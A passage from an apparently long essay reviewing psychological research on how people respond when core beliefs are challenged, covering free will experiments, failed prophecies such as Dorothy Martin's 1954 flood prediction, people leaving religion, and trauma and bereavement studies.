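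*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, describes one such study in detail, with 122 students in the analysis. In the study's story, a woman named Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists can predict how she will vote before she knows it herself, and can even predict her last-second attempts to trick them, but they cannot alter her brain activity.

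Ninety-one per cent of the students agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90 per cent agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent thought that people would lack free will if the technology existed. But in a version with 166 participants, where the scientists changed Jill's vote by altering her brain activity, 80 per cent said she lacked free will and 74 per cent said she was not responsible.

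Belief in free will and responsibility did not change much here. But the students did not have to accept that their own decisions were predictable, and 20 per cent did not agree that the technology could ever exist. People may find it easier to keep a belief when the evidence against it is imagined than when they think the evidence is real.

### Reinterpretation or what people meant all along

Many of these answers preserve responsibility by allowing a free choice to have causes. On this view, Jill acts freely if she votes for her own reasons and nobody interferes, even if those reasons have causes in her brain. Philosophers call the view that free will can coexist with such causes *compatibilism*.

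Nahmias and Thompson think this is roughly what most people meant all along. They describe ordinary people as "theory-lite", meaning confident that they make choices but without a firm view of what makes this possible. If so, the scanner doesn't contradict anything they believe about free will, so they have no belief to reinterpret or defend.

Some of the evidence for this comes from people who had not read about scanners beforehand. In a survey of 330 Americans, 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 per cent agreed that people without souls would lack free will. Other researchers found that people do not mention souls or non-physical minds when they describe free will.

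Nahmias and Thompson also argue that people find an account of the brain threatening, and withhold responsibility, when it seems to explain an action completely without the person's reasons. Students who thought the scanner made Jill's reasons irrelevant were more likely to deny that she was free and responsible. This might help to explain why Crick's passage weakens belief in free will, since readers may take it to mean that their reasoning has no effect on what they do.

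Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants were misreading the story. They gave people the same scenario and asked what Jill could have done after the brain activity that predicted her vote. Of those who said she was free, 69 per cent thought she could still have voted for someone else, and 84 per cent thought she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. The story said the predictions were always correct, so these participants seem to have kept their belief that Jill was free by assuming that her choice was still open.

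A compatibilist could reply that "could have" is ambiguous, and that Jill could have voted differently in the sense that she would have if she had wanted to. Rose and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment about pressing a button with the left or right hand. They asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand, and average agreement was 5.2 on a seven-point scale. This is hard to explain using the compatibilist's sense of "could", and suggests that some people think of free choices as undetermined.

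However, the size of the effect depends on the question. In another version of the button story, only 24 per cent of those who called Jill free said she could still have used her other hand after the brain activity occurred. Nahmias (2015), in *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will*, accepts that some participants probably ignored or rejected parts of his scenarios, but doubts that most did.

The same answer, that Jill is free, can therefore come from people who are thinking in three different ways:

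- Someone who never thought that free will required an uncaused choice has met no threat.
- Someone who assumes that the scanner leaves the choice open has reinterpreted the evidence.
- Someone who used to think that free choices had no causes, but now says that acting on one's own reasons is enough for responsibility, has rescued the value.

To separate these cases, researchers would have to ask people what free will requires both before and after they read the story, which neither team did. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviews psychological studies of what people ordinarily mean by free will. But even if we knew exactly what most people mean, we would not know how a particular person responds when her own view is attacked.

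### Challenges to belief in the soul or God

Neuroscience can also seem to threaten belief in the soul, because it offers physical explanations for things that people credit to the soul, such as moral judgement. Preston, Ritter and Hepler (2013), in *Neuroscience and the soul*, ran two experiments on how reading about neuroscience affects this belief. Belief in the soul was weaker when neuroscience appeared to explain the mind well, and stronger when the text emphasised what neuroscience could not explain. They concluded that people treat the brain and the soul as competing explanations, so a weakness in one makes the other more convincing.

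The meta-analysis on free will offers some independent support for the claim that such beliefs can change. Across 28 experiments, reading texts against free will also weakened belief in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is separate from the body, by 0.29 standard deviations. This drop was at least as large as the change in belief in free will on the same questionnaire.

These results suggest that a woman who values others because they have souls could come to doubt the soul after reading about the brain, but they don't show whether she would then care less about other people. In the survey of Americans, most people who believed in a non-physical essence did not think free will depended on it. They may not think other people's worth depends on it either, but the question did not cover this.

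Belief in God has been harder to shift in the laboratory. In 2012, Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported that prompting people to think analytically made them less religious. Van Elk (2022) notes in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* that a later replication with high statistical power did not find this effect. Reminding people of lost control was expected to strengthen belief in a controlling God, but it did not do so in a large replication. Neither method gives people a reason to think that God does not exist, so we can learn little from these results about how believers respond to a direct argument.

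### Retreat to claims that evidence cannot test

People can also protect a belief by changing the kind of claim they make. Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2015 that beliefs become more attractive when evidence cannot refute them, partly because people can hold such beliefs with more conviction. In one of their experiments, religious people reported stronger belief after reading that science could never settle whether God exists.

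They also propose that people use untestable claims to defend their beliefs. When religious participants faced facts that threatened their views, they gave more untestable reasons for their belief. For example, a believer might stop arguing that prayer heals the sick and say instead that faith gives life meaning. In another experiment, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings that either favoured or contradicted their position. Both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion, rather than fact, when the findings went against them.

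This is a form of reinterpretation, since people keep the original belief and change only how it relates to the evidence. It can be reasonable, because same-sex marriage does raise moral questions that no study of families could settle, and a person who hears a weak factual argument may realise that her view never depended on the facts. But people on both sides emphasised the moral questions mainly when the facts were inconvenient, which suggests that they were partly defending themselves.

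A retreat of this kind could also look like value rescue. Suppose a man opposes cruelty to animals because he thinks all animals feel pain, and then reads that some do not. If he now says that cruelty is wrong whether or not the animal feels pain, he may have found a better reason for his value, or he may have made it immune to evidence. We could try to tell which by asking what would now change his mind.

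### What a single reading passage can reveal

The table shows what happened to the belief and the value in each line of research. It uses behaviour and moral judgements as proxies for values because few of the experiments measured values directly.

| Research | Belief | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, 2008 | Free will: weakened | Honesty: more cheating |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2020 | Free will: not reliably weakened | Honesty: no consistent change |
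| Genschow and colleagues, 2022 | Free will: slightly weakened | Antisocial behaviour: no change after correction |
| Nahmias and Thompson, 2014 | Free will: kept by most | Responsibility: kept by most |
| Preston and colleagues, 2013 | Soul: weakened or strengthened, depending on the text | Not measured |
| Replication on analytic thinking | God: no change | Not measured |
| Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015 | Religious and political views: kept, with less testable reasons | Not measured separately |

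In the free will experiments, behaviour changed much less reliably than belief. This is some evidence that ordinary honesty does not depend closely on what a person thinks about free will at that moment. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so they can attribute the average change in belief to the texts.

It is less clear that participants changed their minds. Texts against free will had a larger effect when researchers measured the belief immediately (0.38) than when participants did another task first (0.21). These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest the effect faded within one session. The texts may have brought arguments against free will to mind for a few minutes without changing what readers believed. Some readers may also have repeated what they had just read because they thought the experimenter expected it.

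Genschow and colleagues point out that strong beliefs should influence behaviour the most, but a short text is also the least likely to change them. An experiment that changes only weak beliefs could therefore miss the people whose values depend most on the belief.

Unlike a student who has read one page, someone who gives up a belief permanently will meet the arguments again over several months, discuss them with friends and face decisions that the old belief would have guided. In that time her values could weaken, or she could find other reasons for them. Finding no extra cheating ten minutes after a reading task doesn't show which will happen.

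## Groups after failed prophecies and people who leave a religion

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes lose beliefs they have built their lives on. Some quit a job because of a prophecy that then fails, and others grow up in a church and leave it as adults. Researchers can study how these people respond over months or years instead of minutes.

The best-known case is a small group in the American Midwest that expected a catastrophic flood in December 1954. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a year before Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance. Their book became a standard source on how belief survives contrary evidence. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with the researchers' newly unsealed notes and concluded that its central claims were false.

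### The flying-saucer group in the 1956 book

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Lillian Laughead and her husband Charles, a doctor who lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings. Festinger and his colleagues joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

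Festinger, Riecken and Schachter predicted in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that people who had invested heavily in a belief, and who had other believers around them, would keep it after it failed and try harder to spread it. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes their reasoning that a belief seems more correct when more people accept it. New converts would therefore make the contradiction easier to bear.

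On the night of 20 December, Martin several times sent her followers outside to meet saucers that did not come. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Believers who had refused most interviews now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and wait for the saucers again.

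The message was a reinterpretation that let the group explain why there had been no flood without admitting that the prophecy was false. According to the book, Martin and the Laugheads kept their faith, and legal trouble broke up the group. Martin fled Chicago because she feared confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight accusations of insanity to keep their children.

### Kelly's account of the same group

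Kelly argues that the group had been recruiting all along. In the spring of 1954, Martin's messages told her to "spread the news". In August, Charles Laughead sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, a magazine about flying saucers, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings.

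The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots. Festinger and colleagues included this in their account of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin talked with an air force sergeant for about an hour and a half, and the book uses this as an example of how much energy the group was now putting into recruiting.

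Some of Kelly's own evidence has a similar problem. He cites notes from 18 and 19 December to show that the group recruited before the prophecy failed, but by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected. Festinger and colleagues could reasonably count that as the first failure. The evidence from the spring and summer is stronger because it comes from well before any saucer was due in December.

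The group did little recruiting afterwards, and an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw none. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and she later told a newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She then taught for decades as Sister Thedra. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, and according to Kelly none of them defends the prophecy or the message about the cancelled flood.

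Kelly describes Martin as recanting, but neither Martin nor Laughead plainly admitted a mistake. Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which would make the prophecy true in a different sense. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the prediction but kept the worldview behind it, including their belief in messages from space, while the rest of the group dispersed. Kelly found no good evidence that anyone's belief in the prophecy lasted.

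The observers also influenced what happened. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual role. After the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed them to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then returned to the house and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

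Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream about being rescued from a flood and pretended to receive messages from space. Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams and a colleague also helped stop a child welfare inquiry into the Laughead family. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group. Much of the social support that was meant to sustain belief therefore came from people who were pretending to believe.

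Kelly concludes that Riecken drove Martin to write the message. The timing supports this, but Martin had already tried to explain the failure before Riecken walked out, so she might have found a similar explanation without him. Kelly also accuses the researchers of knowing that their main claims were false. Their notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting, and they left much of it out of their account. It is harder to tell whether they had persuaded themselves that recruiting had increased.

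Festinger's later summary is hard to defend. In 1957 he wrote that 25 to 30 people had believed completely in Martin's messages, but *When Prophecy Fails* had counted 33 people at the meetings in Michigan and described only eight of them as heavily committed.

### Whether dissonance theory survives the correction

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruiting. He pointed out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed, and he thought the study's flaws undermined the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposed.

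Kelly had anticipated part of this objection. He pointed out that beliefs about aliens and psychic messages were common in the circles where Martin found her followers, and did not depend on her prophecy. He also noted that Festinger and colleagues had applied a narrower standard to other groups. When Christ did not return in 1844, as followers of the preacher William Miller had expected, Festinger's team counted this as evidence against Miller's movement but not against Christianity.

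The general claim that people dislike contradictions and try to reduce them can still be true given Kelly's correction. Abandoning a failed prophecy removes the contradiction, just as explaining the failure away does. But because the theory allows both responses, we can't use it to predict which will occur. The prediction that committed believers would recruit harder was more specific, and the group no longer provides good evidence for it. The laboratory evidence is little help here, because the largest replication did not find the effect of free choice that the theory predicts.

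### How other groups responded

As early as 1985, Melton rejected the claim about recruiting because later researchers had failed to repeat the finding. But he thought that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy, because a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs, rituals and friendships, and members can still rely on the rest.

Melton described two responses that tend to occur together. In the first, *spiritualisation*, members decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. In the second, *reaffirmation*, they pray together and encourage each other to stay in the group. This differs from reaffirmation in the meaning maintenance model because the members recommit to the same faith instead of turning to an unrelated value.

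The Millerites did both. Miller had predicted Christ's return for 1843 and then for 1844, and by Melton's estimate about 50,000 people followed him. On the last predicted date, 22 October 1844, a group in Port Gibson, New York, waited in a barn until midnight. Some left at dawn, and the others prayed and then went to comfort fellow believers. On the way, their leader Hiram Edson concluded that on 22 October Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven, where he had work to do before coming to earth. The believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists. Others proposed new dates, though fewer people accepted each one, and Miller admitted that he had been wrong.

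Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal group was an even closer test of the 1956 book. About 135 members spent 42 days in fallout shelters to survive a nuclear war they expected. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they said yes. They reread their prophecies, decided that none had actually predicted an immediate attack, and concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. Reporters were watching, but the group made no extra effort to recruit. Kelly counts this case as evidence against both the claim that believers keep their conviction and the claim that they try to recruit others, although in Melton's account the members said their faith had grown stronger.

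*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect that entered fallout shelters in April 1980, expecting a third of the world's population to die within an hour. According to Kelly, an earlier study found that the failed prophecy had reduced the sect's size, conviction and enthusiasm. He also cites two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions.

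The table gives the responses and outcomes in these and two other cases that Melton described.

| Group | Expected event | Response | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of Joanna Southcott | Birth of a holy child to Southcott, aged 64, in 1814 | Reinterpretation: the child had gone straight to heaven | Most followers stayed |
| Millerites | Return of Christ in 1844 | Reinterpretation by some, new dates from others | Split into several groups |
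| Martin's group | Flood in 1954 | Reinterpretation for a few days, then abandonment | Dissolved |
| Pentecostal shelter group | Nuclear war | Reinterpretation: God had tested their faith | Together after leaving the shelters |
| Universal Link | A cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967 | Reinterpretation: spiritual energies had arrived unseen | Active a year later |
| Baha'i sect | Nuclear war in 1980 | Further predictions | Smaller and less enthusiastic |
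| Jehovah's Witnesses | Several dates up to 1975 | Revised dates and chronology | Survived, with less recruiting |

A group that sets a new date partly revises its beliefs, because it admits the old date was wrong, but it also protects the belief that the event will come. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, however, attributes most of the Jehovah's Witnesses' date changes to new interpretations of biblical chronology rather than to failed predictions.

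### Groups that leave no records

The table probably overstates how often groups survive. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argued that research on this subject suffers from *survivorship bias*, because groups that lasted are easier to find. A surviving church has members to interview and often writes its own history, while a group that broke up after a few weeks may leave only a short newspaper story.

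Suppose 100 groups make a prediction and 80 of them dissolve when it fails. If historians later find all 20 survivors but only five of the groups that dissolved, they will conclude that 80 per cent of groups survive, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

Kelly found that dissolution was the most common outcome even in the published cases. He also disputed several cases that earlier scholars had counted as survivals. Of five groups that Melton cited, Kelly reported that two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members and one could not be traced. In another influential review, published in 1999, Lorne Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though his own source acknowledged that it no longer existed.

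Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing groups before the predicted date, as Festinger and colleagues did. Researchers also need to know how many similar groups dissolve without a failed prophecy. Kelly notes that local flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months, so Martin's group might have broken up soon anyway.

Kelly also found that groups did better when their prophecies came from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they came from a leader's personal revelations. This helps explain the difference between Martin and the Millerites. Edson could keep trusting the Bible and decide that Miller had misread it, but the failed messages from space cast doubt on Martin, who had received them. Size may matter too, since a movement of 50,000 can lose most of its members and still have enough left to form a church.

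A group can survive even if many of its members leave, so its survival is weak evidence of what the typical believer does. These researchers also did not measure whether people who lost faith in a prophecy became less kind or less honest. Studies of people who leave a religion come closer to measuring this.

### What people keep after leaving a religion

The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues use the term *religious residue* for the thoughts, values and habits that persist after someone stops identifying as religious. *Religious residue* (2021) compares people who were currently religious, formerly religious and never religious. The first study surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and 21 per cent said they had once been religious but no longer were. In all three places, currently religious people rated themselves highest on helpfulness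 and on concern that everyone should do well, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

The second study, which was preregistered, also measured behaviour. The 1,626 participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey. Former believers gave less money than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. Among those who volunteered time, however, current believers offered more minutes than both other groups. Young (2020) pointed out in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that participants had answered questions about their religious identity first, which might have prompted current and former believers to act more generously. Van Tongeren thought this was unlikely because the survey covered so many topics.

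Van Tongeren worked with Philip Schwadel, Sam Hardy and Nathan DeWall on two further projects about morals and values. In *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), they asked samples of 312 and 957 people how much they cared about preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to their group, respect for authority, and purity. Former believers again tended to fall between current believers and people who had never been religious. The exception was fairness, which former and current believers supported about equally, according to Schwadel and Hardy's article in The Conversation, *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are ‘done’*.

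The other project examined ten broad values. Former believers were again in the middle on security, conformity and tradition, and the pattern was strongest among former evangelical Protestants. On benevolence, former believers did not differ reliably from people who had never been religious. But according to Gayman (2021) in *‘Residue effect’*, they were more likely than the never religious to value self-direction, pleasure and achievement. The researchers speculated that people who leave a restrictive religion may particularly enjoy their new freedom.

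Other studies have found less residue, or none. In *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, 766 Spaniards played games in which they could share money. Non-religious people were less generous than religious people, but two subgroups of non-religious people did not differ. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that parents pass on their values. But only about 230 participants were non-religious, so the study could have missed a small difference between the subgroups.

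*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) surveyed 1,304 Americans about cooperative values such as duty to family, courage and deference. Currently religious, formerly religious and never-religious people gave similar answers. Only 20 per cent of the formerly religious said they had ever been deeply committed to their religion.

That last figure suggests a simpler explanation for the other studies. Someone from a mildly religious family may always have had values between those of devout people and those of people with no religion. If many former believers came from such families, their values would fall in the middle even if leaving had changed nothing.

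### Following the same people over time

Studies that follow people before and after they leave a religion can test this explanation. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 632 Chinese Protestants repeatedly over three years, during which 188 stopped calling themselves Protestant. Most of these became non-believers, and a few became Catholic, Buddhist or Taoist.

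Most values changed no more among people who left their religion than among those who stayed. The main exception was stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, which rose more among those who left. Jarrett (2018) reports in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* that in the first survey, those who later left already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about self-direction, pleasure and power. A researcher who surveyed them only after they left might have attributed these differences to their loss of faith.

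Hui and colleagues suggested that values may begin to change long before a person leaves. Private doubt could cause this. Alternatively, people who have always disliked conformity may be less comfortable in a church and more likely to leave. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start surveying people before they began to doubt.

The American project on values followed the same young people for 10 to 11 years, from adolescence into their twenties. Schwadel and Hardy report that the longer ago people had left religion, the more their morals and values resembled those of people who had never been religious, as we would expect if religious residue fades. But the people who left longest ago may also have left youngest and had the least religious upbringing, which would partly explain the pattern.

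People who joined a religion during the project valued security even more than people who had been religious throughout. Schwadel told Gayman that the data could not show whether religion had taught them to value security or had attracted people who already valued it.

The third study in *Religious residue* has the largest sample, 31,604 people in New Zealand surveyed between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, a person was much more likely to leave religion and still volunteer than to leave religion and stop volunteering. But volunteering may be a stable habit for anyone, as Young noted, and plenty of non-religious people volunteered too. The more useful comparison is between volunteers who left their religion and similar volunteers who stayed. By contrast, in the US survey behind *Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates*, people who had been religious at 16 but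 later left gave less to charity and were less likely to have volunteered recently than people who stayed religious.

Political views seem to change more clearly. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines data on 11,017 people in three countries, some of whom the researchers followed over time. Former believers became more liberal after they left, so residue does not extend to everything people learn in a religious community.

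*Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) covers the longest interval. Chen and Streib studied 502 people in Germany and the United States, measuring them about eight years before and eight years after some of them left their childhood religion. Those who left had been less religious than the others before leaving and remained so afterwards. In an earlier abstract, Chen and Streib wrote that a drift towards religious indifference seemed to overturn the signs of residue. Their measures mostly concerned religion and personality, so they do not show whether concern for other people faded too.

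There is little sign that leaving a religion generally harms people's health or self-restraint. About half of the leavers in Hui and colleagues' study at first had fewer symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and the other half had more. *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) followed 6,592 Americans who had stopped attending services. Over ten years, neither their health nor their smoking, heavy drinking or cannabis use got worse. If their self-restraint had depended on going to church, we would expect some of these habits to get worse. However, people can stop attending without losing their faith.

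### Why values might persist

People who leave a religion may keep some of its values because they still believe. Van Tongeren notes in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* that some people leave because they object to their religious community or its rules, but continue to believe in God privately. Researchers at Bielefeld University studied people who had left a religion without joining another. In the United States, 36 per cent wanted to live without religion, 40 per cent continued to practise privately and 24 per cent were drawn to new forms of religion. In Germany, 59 per cent wanted no religion and 38 per cent practised privately.

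For others, losing belief is painful. The teenagers in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* described fearing hell and then mourning their lost beliefs before they began to adapt. Averages that combine such people with those who were never committed, or who still believe, show little about what happens to a value when a person loses the belief that supported it.

A man who worked at a food bank as a Christian might still work there after losing his faith. If he once thought that feeding the hungry mattered because Christ commanded it, and now thinks it matters because hunger is painful, this would be value rescue. He should then be able to explain his new reason, and his concern should last even if he moves to a city where he knows nobody.

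Or he may keep going because he has always spent Thursday evenings there and most of his friends do too. If habit and friendship sustain his concern, it should weaken as he drops the habit and loses touch with his friends. This explanation fits the evidence that residue fades. It also fits the stronger effect among former evangelicals, who tend to have been more active in their churches. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* also linked former believers' spending on religious products to rituals and community. But buying a religious product is a weak test of whether someone still cares about strangers.

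A third possibility is that his concern came before the religious reason for it and never depended on Christianity. If so, it should change little when he leaves, and people with no religious background should often share it. Hui and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since most values changed no more among leavers than among those who stayed. The similar scores for cooperative values in the 2026 survey also fit. The larger donations from former believers fit less well, unless they were already more generous than people who were never religious for some reason other than doctrine.

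The answer may differ between values. Tradition and conformity are closely tied to life in a religious community, so they may well fade as people lose contact with it, while kindness has many other sources of support. Value rescue is the hardest of the three explanations to assess, because these surveys measured how much people cared about something but not why. Someone who has found a new reason to feed the hungry could give the same answers as someone who never needed one.

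## Studies of people after trauma and bereavement

A car crash or an assault can contradict someone's beliefs within seconds, whereas people who leave a religion have often doubted it for years. Experimenters also try to contradict beliefs quickly in the laboratory, but with far less at stake. Psychologists have followed survivors and bereaved people for months or years to see whether their beliefs change and how well they recover. They have studied values less, although their research on goals provides some evidence.

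### Shattered assumptions

In 1992 the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman argued that people rely on three basic assumptions, usually without putting them into words: that the world is benevolent, that events make sense, and that they themselves are worthy. A woman who holds all three will expect strangers to be mostly kind and a decent, careful person like herself to come to little harm. If a stranger attacks her on her way home, she may be unable to reconcile the attack with these assumptions.

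Janoff-Bulman thought that people usually reinterpret bad events to protect their assumptions about the world, and revise them only when an event contradicts them too severely to be reinterpreted. According to *World assumptions and their role when facing trauma in urban Sierra Leone*, she considered such changes rare in adults but believed that trauma could shatter the assumptions and lead to mental health problems.

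To test the theory, researchers usually give people the World Assumption Scale, which has 32 statements meant to cover eight beliefs within the three broad assumptions. Psychologists dispute whether the statements measure eight separate beliefs. In *Structural Validity of the World Assumption Scale*, van Bruggen, ten Klooster and colleagues (2018) reported that they did so consistently among 1,791 patients with post-traumatic complaints.

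A more serious problem is that most researchers have measured people's beliefs only once, while the theory concerns how those beliefs change. *World assumptions, posttraumatic stress and quality of life after a natural disaster* makes this criticism. Suppose assault survivors see the world as less benevolent than other people do. The assault may have changed their view, or growing up in a dangerous neighbourhood may have given them both a darker view and a higher risk of assault.

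### Park's meaning-making model

Park (2010), in *Making Sense of the Meaning Literature*, combined Janoff-Bulman's account with several similar ones. In her model, people have a *global meaning*, made up of their general beliefs, goals and sense of purpose. When something happens, they form a view of what it means. The wider the gap between this view and their global meaning, the more distress they feel, and the distress drives them to narrow the gap.

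A father might believe that careful people stay safe, and want to see his son grow up. If a drunk driver killed the son, who was a careful driver, the father might decide that his son must have made some mistake (reinterpretation) or accept that careful people can die by chance (revision). Neither would bring back the future he wanted. Park suggests that a thwarted goal like this may cause even more distress than a contradicted belief, although most theorists have concentrated on beliefs.

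Park also separates *meaning making*, the attempt to narrow the gap, from *meaning made*, the result. People who are still trying may feel worse than people who never needed to try, and should feel better only once they succeed. A researcher who measures only the attempts can't tell useful reflection from fruitless brooding.

Some evidence links distress to the gap between an event and a person's beliefs and goals, though Park calls the support modest. Among 169 students who had lost someone within the past year, those who felt that the death clashed more with their beliefs and goals were more distressed. This may be because distressed people see more clashes, but in another study, heart attack patients who thought the attack interfered more with their goals became more depressed over the next four months.

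There is weaker evidence that the gap leads people to change their interpretation. In a study of 108 students who were asked about a recent loss, those who reported a wider gap had more intrusive thoughts and turned more to religion, but they were no more likely to look for a positive way of seeing the loss.

### What people believed before the event

The best test of Janoff-Bulman's theory is to measure people's assumptions before anything happens to them. Park reviewed three studies that did this.

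- Gluhoski and Wortman (1996) questioned a community sample twice, three years apart. People who had suffered certain kinds of trauma in between felt more vulnerable, but they also believed more strongly in justice. They did not become more fatalistic.
- Rini and colleagues (2004) followed 100 mothers whose children were having bone marrow transplants. Stressful events over six months predicted modest changes in the mothers' beliefs about benevolence and chance, but not in their belief that outcomes depend on what people do.
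- Kaler and colleagues (2008) followed a large group of students for two months. On average, those who experienced a trauma during that time changed none of the eight beliefs on the World Assumption Scale.

Park concluded that the idea that stressful events shatter people's assumptions had minimal support. The rise in belief in justice is especially hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the theory were right, trauma should make the world seem less fair.

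Studies comparing bereaved people with others have had equally mixed results. In one study, bereaved parents saw the world as less benevolent and themselves as less worthy than other parents did, but found the world equally meaningful. In another, recently bereaved adults saw the world as more benevolent than other adults did, but less meaningful.

These studies could have missed some people whose assumptions were shattered. In three years, a person has time to lose an assumption and rebuild it, so Park recommends measuring beliefs very soon after the event. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. But two months leaves much less time for recovery, and the traumas in Kaler and colleagues' study were serious enough to meet a psychiatric definition. If most survivors keep their broad assumptions, most never have to decide what to do with a value after losing the belief that supported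 it.

### Contradiction, danger and loss

When people do feel distressed after a trauma, it is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from a contradicted belief. Sleegers and Proulx describe two sources of anxiety, the physical danger and the realisation that the world is less safe and just than one had assumed. An assault causes both at once. A widow may also lose an income, a companion and help with the finances, and research has found that people who lose more resources are more distressed.

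Switching the experimenter during a laboratory study causes no grief, so any effect must come from the anomaly itself. Outside the laboratory, researchers could separate the effects of grief from those of contradicted beliefs by comparing people who suffered the same loss but had held different beliefs beforehand. If contradiction matters, a man who had trusted in a just world should be hit harder by his wife's early death than a man who never had.

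Some of the distress may have begun before the loss. Bonanno (2002) pointed out that no study had yet separated long-lasting grief from existing depression, because almost nobody had interviewed people before the death. His own study of older couples included interviews from before the death. It found that 16 per cent of the widowed participants became distressed after the death and stayed so, while another 8 per cent had been depressed all along. In a follow-up four years after the death, those who had been depressed all along struggled most with questions about meaning. A researcher who first interviewed them after the death might have concluded that bereavement had damaged their worldview.

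### Searching for meaning after a death

Many clinicians have assumed that bereaved people inevitably search for meaning, that most find it and stop searching, and that they can't recover without finding it. *Searching for meaning in loss* (Davis, Wortman and colleagues, 2000) tested these assumptions on 124 parents whose babies had died and 93 adults who had lost a spouse or child in a motor vehicle crash.

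A substantial minority had never searched for meaning and seemed relatively well adjusted. Fewer than half of each sample had found any meaning, even more than a year after the death. Those who had searched without success were the worst off. Among parents who had lost babies, those who found meaning did about as well as those who never searched. Among people bereaved by crashes, those who found meaning did not differ reliably from those who never searched or those who searched without success.

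People who had found meaning kept searching as hard as those who had not. This is a problem for Park's model, in which people should search less as the gap closes. They may have found only part of an answer, or some people may return to such questions whatever they find.

The proportions vary greatly between studies. The crash figures below come from *Long-Term Effects of Losing a Spouse or Child* (Lehman, Wortman and Williams, 1987), based on interviews with 39 spouses and 41 parents. Park reports the other figures.

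| People | When asked | Had searched | Had found some meaning or an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses bereaved by crashes | 4 to 7 years later | 70% | 32% |
| Parents bereaved by crashes | 4 to 7 years later | 79% | 41% |
| US adults after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2 months later | About 67% | 40% |
| People with tinnitus | While living with the condition | About 60% | 17.5% |

The figures are more extreme in other studies. All 29 people in a 1977 study of accident victims with paralysis had asked "Why me?" Among older widowed people, 71 per cent said six months after their spouse's death that they had not searched for meaning in the past month. Bonanno (2013) concluded that many people, often a majority, cope well with potentially traumatic events and are unlikely to search extensively for meaning.

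People may have different reasons for not searching for meaning after a death. A woman of 80 may have expected to outlive her husband, so his death contradicted nothing she believed. Another person may avoid the subject because it hurts, and a third may already think that deaths have causes but no deeper meaning. Only the second is disengaging, but all three would give the researcher the same answer.

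Answers about finding meaning are just as hard to interpret. One bereaved man told researchers he had made sense of his loss, and explained, "The sense of his death is that there is no sense." When another team asked mothers who had survived sexual abuse as children what meaning they had found in it, many described a loss of trust in the world. A survey could count such a woman as having found meaning, even though her assumptions about the world had collapsed.

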